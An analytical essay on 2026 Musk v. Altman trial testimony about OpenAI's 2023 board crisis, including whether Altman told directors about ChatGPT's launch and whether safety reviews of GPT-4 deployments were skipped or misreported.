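In a letter to the board, more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days, "against the best interests of the company". An employee could agree with these complaints about the board's conduct without believing that Altman had been honest.

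Two of Altman's strongest critics inside the company signed the letter. Murati, who had complained about his management for more than a year, signed first, and Sutskever signed three days after helping to dismiss him. The letter is good evidence that the board had lost the staff's support, including that of the two executives whose complaints it had relied on. But it doesn't show that 750 people had considered the charges and rejected them, because the board had not told them what the charges were.

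The employees also had money at stake. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer that would let them sell some of their shares, and a collapse of the company would probably have ended it. The number of signatures is therefore a less reliable measure of what employees thought about the mission. This doesn't excuse the directors, who should have expected a sudden dismissal to frighten people who would soon be able to sell.

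Sutskever misjudged how OpenAI's employees would react to Altman's dismissal. When Eddy, the OpenAI lawyer, read him a Wall Street Journal passage claiming that he had expected them to cheer, he said he had not expected cheering, but had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he later voted for Altman's return and said he regretted the dismissal. In court he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, but in his deposition he said he had not been worried about losing his shares that weekend.

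### The threat to the company and the Anthropic talks

OpenAI's most serious criticism is that the directors were prepared to let the company collapse. Sutskever described a meeting after the dismissal where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

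Toner's remark is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, though it sounds shocking. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's purpose, and it's possible to imagine an AI company so dangerous that closing it would benefit humanity. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but his answer for November 2023 was "definitely" no. The directors would have needed a reason to think that OpenAI had become that dangerous, and a chief executive's lack of candor is not enough on its own. It is a reason to replace the chief executive, though that is much harder after the staff have left.

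That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, probably on Saturday 18 November. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended very soon after they began.

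Toner did not deny the discussions. She testified that the directors had also considered making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". With most of the staff threatening to leave, merging with a rival that had experienced researchers and managers might have kept the work going.

At the deposition, Eddy hinted at a less innocent explanation by asking Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection and did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. This is weak evidence that the directors removed Altman to help a competitor, and the talks Sutskever described took place after the dismissal. The talks are much better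 evidence of poor planning, because a board that had thought carefully about who would run OpenAI without Altman would not have been considering a merger with a rival a day later.

### Bret Taylor and the WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair of OpenAI's board under the agreement that brought Altman back. He testified after Sutskever, on 11 and 12 May 2026. He told jurors that in February 2025, six months after Musk sued, a group led by Musk's company xAI formally offered to take over OpenAI. "I was surprised," he said, because for-profit investors were proposing to acquire the nonprofit, which seemed to him to contradict "the spirit of the lawsuit".

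Taylor's testimony helped OpenAI on the question of Musk's motives, but it could not settle whether Altman had been candid with the old board. Taylor was not on that board, and most of what he knows about the matter comes from an investigation he helped commission.

The new board had formed a special committee of Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, to oversee a review of the dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as Taylor announced in a December update published by OpenAI (2023). The firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. It considered the complaints the old board had received and other issues it found itself. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

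Some of WilmerHale's findings support Altman. The firm found that the directors had removed him on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, "without a full inquiry" and without giving him a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had not dismissed him over the company's finances, how safe or secure its products were, how fast it was developing them, or what it had told customers and investors.

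Other findings support the directors. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", had believed that the dismissal would reduce internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. The firm, which the new board had hired, also examined the reasons for the dismissal and found that the 17 November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This counts against Altman's suggestion at trial that candor was not the full reason. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

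Many people took the review as an acquittal. One example is the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), although the article's first sentence refers more carefully to wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Conduct that did not *mandate* removal is conduct the board was not obliged to act on. A chief executive could mislead his directors several times without meeting that standard. The board's discretion does not show that he misled anyone either, because a board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in him.

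The finding about the announcement is limited in a similar way, because an announcement can accurately describe why directors acted even if the directors were mistaken. WilmerHale's finding of "a breakdown in trust" is consistent with Altman having lied to the board, with Murati and Sutskever having given the board a distorted picture of him, or with both.

The finding about safety is compatible with Toner's and McCauley's testimony, because they complained about Altman's honesty about safety reviews. But it weakens the claim that the board dismissed him because a particular OpenAI product was dangerous.

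The investigation would be more convincing if Altman had had no say in choosing the directors who oversaw it. Those directors, Taylor and Summers, joined the board through the negotiations over his return. In court, Molo pressed Altman about his conditions for coming back, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. Molo also showed jurors texts among Altman, Nadella and Taylor from the weekend after the dismissal, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

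This doesn't prove that the review was biased. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, who testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. He said he had been "too removed" to judge the integrity of the investigation itself. Some of the findings were unwelcome to Altman. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, was still a director when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo's agreement matters more than Taylor's confidence because D'Angelo had seen the original evidence. But by then he may have been judging what was best for the company rather than whether the accusations had been true.

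On the day it released the summary, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and appointed three new directors. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. A hotline lets staff report concerns without going through the chief executive, which would have been useful to a board that relied so heavily on Murati's screenshots.

OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report. The public summary does not describe any specific conversation between Altman and a director, or include a finding on whether he told the truth in one. Readers can't tell which of Sutskever's allegations the lawyers tested, what Kwon or Lightcap told them, if asked, or whether Altman admitted to leaving anything out.

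## Whether the board was told before ChatGPT was released

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and all three former directors said under oath that the board had not heard about it beforehand. This should be the easiest of their complaints to check, because it depends on whether Altman sent a message, not on what he meant. Altman has disputed Toner's account of the launch, but in his 2024 reply he did not claim to have told the directors it was coming.

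### What each director said

Zilis gave the strongest account, testifying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch going ahead "without any semblance of board communication". Robertson and colleagues reported that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. The directors discussed it at a board meeting, according to *OpenAI*, a page of live trial coverage by Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026). Zilis left the board in March 2023, so the meeting must have taken place within about four months of the launch.

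The Khaleej Times report uses a shortened version of Zilis's words that could mislead readers about the order of events. It presents them as a sign of turmoil while the company "prepared for the blockbuster release", which suggests that the directors objected in advance. They could not have done so because they knew nothing about the launch, and the fuller quotation shows that Zilis was describing something that had already happened.

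Toner said she found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised. She sounded more resigned than Zilis, but their accounts don't conflict, since a director can expect to be left out and still object. The difference suggests that "extreme concern" was Zilis's own description of a mood that varied among directors.

Reports also differ on how Toner heard the news. She testified that the board learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In the Business Insider account excerpted by Slashdot, she first learned of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both could be true if that director passed the question on and Toner then looked at Twitter. Altman didn't tell her in either account, so the difference matters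 little to the main complaint. The question suggests that the employee thought the board ought to know and suspected that it didn't.

Local News Matters (2026) seems to have confused ChatGPT with GPT-4, a more powerful model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It applied Toner's remark that the board "did not know about it beforehand" to the release of "ChatGPT-4". The directors had known about GPT-4 for months before its release. In deposition excerpts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that OpenAI demonstrated it to the board in the summer of 2022. The directors complained that nobody told them about ChatGPT, while their complaints about GPT-4 concern safety reviews.

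McCauley gave the least detailed evidence about the launch. A lawyer asked her in the deposition whether one of the incidents behind Altman's dismissal was his "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release", and she answered "Yes". She was only agreeing to the lawyer's description, so her answer doesn't show what she knew or when. It does establish that the launch was still one of the directors' grievances a year later.

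The three accounts agree on the central fact, but they are not fully independent, since the women sat on the same board and presumably discussed the launch at the time. Zilis's agreement is useful because she took no part in the dismissal and had no need to justify it, although her ties to Musk raise other doubts about her account.

### Who "the entire board" was

Three of the nonprofit board's nine members worked at OpenAI when ChatGPT came out: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Altman announced the launch himself, and Brockman, the company's president, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, presumably knew about it. The statement that "the board" did not know can therefore only be about the six outside directors: D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner and Zilis.

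Zilis's statement that the "entire board" voiced extreme concern is probably not literally true either, since Altman was on the board and presumably did not complain about his own silence. She may have meant that every outside director complained, or that several did and nobody disagreed.

Sutskever distinguished between the full board and its independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Molo asked him why he had not sent his memo about Altman to "the entire board", and he replied that he had been having the discussions "with the independent directors only".

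It would be a poor defence of Altman to say that a third of the board knew about ChatGPT, because the directors who knew were the managers whom the others were supposed to supervise. As chief executive, Altman had the main duty to keep the board informed. But if Sutskever knew about the launch, he could have told the outside directors just as easily, and there is no sign in their testimony that he did.

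The claim that Hoffman, Hurd and D'Angelo were concerned currently depends on Zilis's word "entire". It would help to know whether Hoffman objected to the silence over ChatGPT, because his objection would be hard to attribute to hostility towards Altman or unusual worry about AI safety. He was an early supporter of the company, and in October 2022 Altman described him in a private message as "generally a good board member", even while the two were at odds over a rival company that Hoffman had co-founded.

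### Being told and being asked

Short accounts of the trial tend to combine four separate questions: whether Altman told the board in advance, whether he needed its approval, whether anyone had reviewed ChatGPT for safety, and whether not telling the board did any harm. The directors' testimony answers only the first.

None of the three is reported to have said that Altman needed the board's permission to release ChatGPT. Zilis complained about a lack of communication, and McCauley agreed that Altman had failed to inform the board. That complaint doesn't depend on a right of approval, because a board can reasonably expect to hear about a launch even if it has no wish to veto it. But breaking a rule that required the board's consent would have been much more serious than forgetting, or not bothering, to mention a product.

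OpenAI's founders had considered requiring a board's approval before releasing dangerous technology. In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk a small safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he proposed bylaws under which "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity" would need the board's consent before release. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes both emails, which are exhibits in the case. Musk objected to other parts of the November plan, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever adopted the consent clause. Even if it did, few people in November 2022 would have thought that a chatbot built on a months-old model put humanity at risk.

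The emails still support the directors' case a little. A board can veto a dangerous release only if it hears about the release beforehand. If the chief executive alone decides which products are too minor to mention, he also decides which ones the directors can consider vetoing.

The excerpts from McCauley's deposition describe six incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal. Three concern safety reviews, and all three involve GPT-4 or its later versions. The only complaint about ChatGPT is that Altman did not inform the board. Directors who were building a case about safety reviews would probably have said so if they believed ChatGPT had skipped one. Their testimony therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI failed to review ChatGPT thoroughly, though it doesn't show that the review was thorough either.

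It is also hard to show that not telling the board did harm. If Altman had emailed the directors a week earlier and described a small public demonstration of an existing model, they would probably have let it go ahead. They might have asked how OpenAI planned to deal with misuse, or how competitors would react. In their October 2023 paper, Toner and her co-authors linked ChatGPT's release to a rush among other companies to cut corners. But the launch would have caused that harm, and not telling the board contributed to it only if the directors would otherwise have stopped or delayed the release.

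The directors' better argument is that the silence damaged their trust in Altman, though the damage took time to have any effect. Local News Matters reported that Zilis voted to approve the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. She left the board that March, so she voted within a few months of voicing "extreme concern", and the deal was the largest Altman had ever brought to the board. A director can support a deal and still object to how the chief executive communicates, but her vote suggests that she saw the launch as a problem to raise with Altman and not yet as a reason to doubt that he should run the company.

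### Toner's podcast interview and the replies

The complaint became famous two years before the trial, when Toner gave it as her first example in an interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, released on 28 May 2024. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, as quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

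Altman answered later that week. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist and the chief executive of The Atlantic, was interviewing him by video link at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Switzerland. Thompson repeated the claim that the board had learned of the release from Twitter and asked, "Is that accurate?" The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*. Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events and did not want to give a line-by-line refutation. He then made three points:

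- OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" at the time and had not expected what happened.
- GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had been available for about eight months.
- The company had held many discussions with its board about "a release plan that we were moving towards".

Thompson had asked a yes-or-no question, and Altman did not say that the directors had known about ChatGPT before its release. His first two points are reasons he might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, and he would hardly have needed them if he had mentioned it.

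Altman's remark about a release plan comes closest to a denial, but it is ambiguous. Moments later, he said that OpenAI had long since finished training GPT-4 and was "figuring out a gradual release plan to that". The plan he had discussed with the board may have been mainly for GPT-4. In that case he and Toner could both be right, because the directors would have heard a good deal about GPT-4 but nothing about ChatGPT before its release.

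Accounts of the exchange differ. SHOOTonline set Toner's claim beside Altman's words "I disagree with her recollection of events", which on their own look like a flat denial. The online essay *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which is generally sceptical of Toner, concluded that Altman "appears to accept this claim" and that the claim was true. The essay's reading is more accurate, though "accept" is a little strong, since Altman had just said that he very significantly disagreed.

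Taylor and Summers replied for the new board in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and had built it on a model that was already more than eight months old. They had not been directors in 2022, and they too did not say that the old board had known in advance. They also said that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company, but this is evidence about his conduct in 2024, soon after he had briefly lost his job over the question of his candor.

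### Was it only a research preview?

The defence that nobody expected much from ChatGPT is well supported, including by what Altman said at the time. On launch day he called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release", in posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Forbes later reported that OpenAI had nearly decided not to release it. According to an Atlantic article quoted in the essay on Toner's interview, many employees who weren't directly involved didn't realise the launch had happened. Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess, 100,000, was far too low.

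It would be unfair to judge Altman's silence by how famous ChatGPT later became. Zilis called the launch "that whole massive thing", but it wasn't yet massive on the morning of 30 November. A chief executive can't tell directors about every small release, and this looked like one to people inside the company.

The Atlantic reported that some employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. This partly helps Altman, because it makes it less likely that the board was the only group he didn't tell. But outside directors responsible for OpenAI's mission might well have wanted to know that the company was opening a chatbot to the public without some of its safety staff noticing.

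The argument that the model was already available is weaker. Developers had been able to build GPT-3.5 into their own software through OpenAI's programming interface since March 2022, but ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser talk to a version of it. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, defended the company by saying that ChatGPT was "much more aligned" than the model already on offer, meaning better trained to behave as its makers intended. That may have made each conversation less risky, but a board that is supposed to look after the public's interest has reason to care about how many people can use a model, as well as how capable it is. Altman seemed to think the new way of using the model mattered, since he predicted in a launch-day post that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think".

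Calling ChatGPT a research preview can also excuse only the silence before the launch. Once the product became a sensation, a chief executive would be expected to tell his directors quickly what had happened and what the company planned to do. It is unclear when Altman first did so. Zilis used the phrase "without any semblance of board communication", but she may have been talking only about the period before the release.

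Toner had anticipated this kind of reply, saying on the podcast that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident. But some innocent explanations are true, and an incident that has one should count for less, however many others are on the list. The essay on her interview applied a stricter test. It would treat the launch as misconduct only if Altman had broken a specific rule or expectation set by the board, and none had become public. That test seems too strict for a complaint about candor, because a chief executive can lack candor without breaking any rule. It would be the right test for a charge of deliberate concealment, but the evidence about ChatGPT doesn't support that charge.

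### What the directors had heard about release plans

One trial exhibit lends some support to Altman's claim that he discussed release plans with the board. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he emailed the directors about OpenAI's strategy on open-source models, which outsiders can download and run. He wrote that the company wanted to create and release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, and to do so "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, a rival, had been releasing its models openly. Altman added that the directors would discuss the strategy further at their next meeting, according to the text published by Willison.

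The email and the GPT-4 demonstration that summer show that Altman kept the board informed of some things. He told the directors about a product that did not yet exist and openly gave a competitive reason for wanting it. Toner's remark that she was used to the board not being informed fairly describes her experience, but it can't mean that directors never heard about releases in advance.

The email is also awkward for Altman because it raises the question of why a planned model at the level of GPT-3 was worth a message to the board when a public chatbot built on the newer GPT-3.5 was not. He could reasonably answer that an open release deserves more of a board's attention, because a company can switch off a website but can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Still, the email shows that keeping the directors informed took little effort.

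The timing of the decision to launch ChatGPT may partly explain why the board wasn't told beforehand. It is unclear when OpenAI made that decision, or whether the board met between 1 October and 30 November. If the company decided late, the launch could have fallen between meetings without anyone intending to hide it. Altman's failure to mention ChatGPT would look much worse if the directors met in November and discussed open-source strategy while the chatbot was nearly ready.

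D'Angelo could probably say more than anyone about what the outside directors had heard. By Toner's account, he became more engaged in the board's work after seeing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, so he was paying close attention in the months when Altman says he was discussing a release plan. D'Angelo also stayed on the board after Altman returned, so it is harder to dismiss him as a disappointed opponent.

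The minutes of the later meeting, where Zilis said the directors discussed the launch, would be better still. They might show who complained, how strongly, and whether Altman apologised, explained himself or said that he had told them. It is unconfirmed whether any minutes have become public. If the meeting went as Zilis described and Altman was there, he knew by March 2023 at the latest that the outside directors expected to hear about important releases in advance. He could plausibly say that he hadn't thought ChatGPT worth mentioning, but that excuse would be harder to use for a later release.

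## Whether safety reviews were skipped and the board misled

The directors complained that Altman told them nothing about ChatGPT, but on safety reviews they went further and accused him of making false statements. The testimony centres on two incidents. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval, and the outside directors found out by chance. In autumn 2023, Altman allegedly said that a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review.

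Some trial reports merge the India test with the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". But the India test involved an earlier model and took place a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out. The disputes also differ. Microsoft has admitted that it ran the India test before the model had safety approval, so the remaining question is why Altman didn't tell the board. With GPT-4 Turbo, the witnesses disagree even about whether the review took place.

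### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed powerful models before the public could use them. It was separate from OpenAI's nonprofit board and had no power over who ran OpenAI.

Microsoft described the process in 2023, when the UK government asked AI companies for their safety policies. Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2021 and agreed on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that trigger a review. The review was supposed to come before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would cover Microsoft building an OpenAI model into one of its own products. It included finding out what a new model could do. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been reviewed this way. That is compatible with the India incident, since the committee could have reviewed GPT-4 before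 its general release even though Microsoft had already tested an early version without approval.

Neither company seems to have said publicly who sat on the committee. The threshold for requiring a review is obscure too. In August 2024, Senator Warren's office (2024) released a letter in which lawmakers asked Altman what the threshold was, how the committee made its decisions and who could overrule them. They also asked for an account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered. Without knowing the threshold, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

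Toner, who watched the committee's procedures develop while she was a director, testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson and colleagues. She said making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" because developers throw things together to see what happens and have no clear-cut way to test the result for safety. Reviewers therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgement, and their early attempts would probably be rough. Local News Matters reported that Toner was still worried about the committee's "fragility" at the time of her deposition.

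Her description weakens the directors' case a little. If the reviews were slapdash in 2022, skipping one reduced the public's protection less than it seems. But if there is no reliable test for safety, nobody can be confident that a model is harmless before the reviewers have looked at it.

### Microsoft's test in India

In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot known as "Sidney" in India, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot was part of a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine and apparently ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. The Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test.

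Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. If that is right, Microsoft bears most of the blame for the test. But it would also mean that someone at OpenAI knew about the plan in advance, which makes it harder to explain why the company's leaders did not tell the outside directors.

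Farrow and Marantz also reported that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the test. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, a blog post about the investigation. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the journalists that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

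The account of the hallway conversation comes from journalists, but Toner supported its main point under oath. She testified that the directors learned afterwards that Microsoft had released a version of the model without the committee's approval. By one account, a director also first learned of the ChatGPT launch from an employee's question.

Altman's silence about India is harder to excuse than his silence about ChatGPT, which looked like a small demonstration of an existing model. In India, OpenAI's most important partner had given the public access to an unreleased model, bypassing a committee the two companies had created to prevent that. It was clear even then why directors responsible for OpenAI's mission would want to know.

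The board also had to decide that winter whether to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Directors would have had good reason to ask how Microsoft treated the safety process it already shared with OpenAI. It is not clear whether they knew about India when they voted, because the date of McCauley's hallway conversation is not clear.

Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened. It changed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cites a June 2024 New York Times article. At trial, Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to keep their client out of OpenAI's internal quarrels. Robertson and colleagues joked that whenever one of them questioned a witness, it was to ask, "And Microsoft wasn't there?" Microsoft can distance itself from most of what happened in OpenAI's boardroom this way, but it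 ran the India test itself.

Altman might say he left the test out of the briefing because he regarded it as Microsoft's mistake and expected the two companies to resolve it. It is unclear whether he has ever given this or any other explanation.

Another complaint from the same winter may be more serious than the silence about India. According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If Hagey's sources are right, Altman made a false statement directly to the directors about something that the committee's records could confirm or disprove. He might have been told that the other two approvals were on their way and spoken too soon. But a board that depends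 on the chief executive to report the results of safety reviews needs him to distinguish approvals that have been granted from those that are only expected.

### What Altman said about the lawyers

Murati gave the fullest account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in the deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She found "misalignment" between the two men and confirmed that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

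A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department. "No," Murati said.

Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* supports that. Sutskever's memo to the directors had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (Deployment Safety Board). OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, called the episode "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him about that section, and asked about GPT-4 Turbo by name.

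Murati knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but not necessarily everything OpenAI's lawyers had told Altman. He could have spoken to someone else in the legal department, or taken a vague remark from Kwon as permission. Eddy seems to have been exploring something like this when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon had still been general counsel at the time. If Kwon had already moved to another job, his opinion was not automatically the legal department's. Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title.

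This would be a good defence if Altman could name the lawyer who cleared the model, but it is unclear whether he has tried to. When The Verge asked him why the old directors had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

Murati's account is probably right. She acted on her doubts at the time by sending the model for review, and Sutskever recorded her version in his memo long before anyone questioned her for this lawsuit. She also avoided exaggerating. When asked whether she had perceived Altman as candid, truthful and honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, could say more about what happened than anyone except Altman.

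The evidence about what Altman told the nonprofit board is less precise than the evidence that he misled Murati. Toner testified that Altman told the board GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review, Local News Matters reported. According to Business Insider, McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department told him the review was unnecessary.

Whether a model needs a review is partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide whether it has reached the threshold, and a chief executive can honestly get that wrong. But if Altman claimed that the lawyers had cleared the model, he would have known whether that was true. If he repeated that claim to the directors, and Murati is right about Kwon, he gave the board false information on a safety question to reassure it. If he told the directors only that no review was needed, McCauley may have learned about the supposed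 legal clearance from Sutskever's memo, in which case her testimony would add nothing to Murati's.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the review?

Toner and Murati seem to contradict each other on whether the committee reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. According to Local News Matters, Toner's concerns about Altman grew when OpenAI released the model in November 2023 without the committee's review. Molo, Musk's lawyer, also asserted that there was no review when he questioned Schizer. Murati said she had made sure the review happened.

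Murati was in a much better position to know than Toner, who depended on other people for information about OpenAI's operations. Murati was the chief technology officer and was describing something she had done herself. Her version also makes the episode less damaging to Altman, even though she was otherwise accusing him of telling her something untrue. She had some reason to present herself as careful, but that is a weak motive for inventing a review that OpenAI's and Microsoft's records could disprove.

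There is also less evidence for a skipped review than the number of reports suggests. The Piedmont Exedra article that describes GPT-4 Turbo as released without a review first appeared on Local News Matters, so the two outlets are one source. The article attributes the statement to Molo, who was asking Schizer to assume it was true. The Local News Matters report on Toner paraphrases her on this point and seems to confuse ChatGPT with GPT-4 elsewhere. Toner may have said something narrower, for example that Altman had wanted to release the model without a review.

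When Eddy asked Sutskever at his deposition whether GPT-4 Turbo "actually went through the DSB", Sutskever replied, "I don't know." He had included the episode in a document meant to support Altman's dismissal without finding out whether the review took place.

Both women could still be telling the truth if Murati sent the model to the committee and OpenAI released it before the committee finished. Toner would then be right that the release came without an approved review, and Murati would be right that the model went through the process. A dated record of the committee's decision would show whether it came before the release, but it is unconfirmed whether any such record is public. Without one, it seems more likely than not that the committee reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. The India test is a much clearer case of a missed approval.

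If GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed, Altman's alleged statement did less harm but was no more honest. Murati's account also gives some support to Toner's worry that the committee was fragile. By that account, the model went through the process because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and asked a colleague. A more trusting or busier executive could easily have taken him at his word.

### Campbell on precedent and Murati on management

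Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, testified for Musk's side on 7 May. She joined the company in 2021 and left in 2024, after it dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for the risks of artificial general intelligence. She said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she arrived and became more focused on products.

She testified that the model Microsoft deployed in India did not present a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She still objected to the missing approval because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." She wanted safety processes that people knew were "being followed reliably".

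This argument is sensible, and it doesn't require evidence that GPT-4 hurt users in India. Staff who get used to skipping reviews of models they believe are safe may also skip the review of a dangerous model they wrongly believe is safe. Reviews are partly meant to find out whether a model is safe. Schizer, Musk's nonprofit expert, likewise said that the process was what mattered.

The thresholds were presumably there to keep the committee from wasting time on trivial changes and paying less attention to the models that matter. That reasoning might apply to GPT-4 Turbo, if it was only a modest improvement on a model the committee had already approved. It doesn't apply to India, where Microsoft put an unreleased model into one of its own products, and Microsoft's own description of the process covers both first releases and downstream deployment.

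The India test also gave some warning of later trouble. Windows Central reported that the chatbot's problems were already evident in November 2022. After Microsoft released Bing Chat more widely in early 2023, it behaved so strangely in long conversations that the company limited each one to five turns. This doesn't contradict Campbell, since a chatbot can be erratic without being very dangerous. But directors who had known about the test could have asked what users in India had seen and whether Microsoft had fixed it.

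Murati, by contrast, described her concerns as purely about management, and Peters presents the dispute over the legal clearance as one example of them. On this view, Altman's statement was a problem because she couldn't run a complicated organization if she had to check what he told her.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly use this to argue that Murati was not accusing the company of releasing a dangerous model. But it does not show that the reviews were unimportant to her, because she made sure that one happened. Her complaint and Campbell's can both be correct. A chief executive who gives unreliable answers about safety reviews creates a management problem for his deputies and an oversight problem for directors, who could not easily check with Kwon as Murati did.

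Campbell's argument is more useful than Murati's testimony for judging whether OpenAI's safety process was working, and it is strongest on India, where the approval was certainly missing. Murati spoke to Altman directly, so her testimony is better evidence about his candor. Campbell could explain why the missing approval mattered, but her reported testimony does not cover what Altman told the nonprofit board.

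Campbell nevertheless signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023. She told jurors she did so because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft. She thought Microsoft would care even less about AI safety, and the India test had given her some reason to think so.

Under cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. This was embarrassing for Musk, who was asking a court to intervene at OpenAI while running a competitor that his own witness thought was probably less careful. Campbell had not worked on safety at xAI as she had at OpenAI, so her opinion is weak evidence about xAI. It also has no bearing on what happened in India, because OpenAI could have had a better approach to safety than xAI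 and still not told its directors that Microsoft had ignored one of its safety practices.

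## Altman's outside investments and the Helion deal

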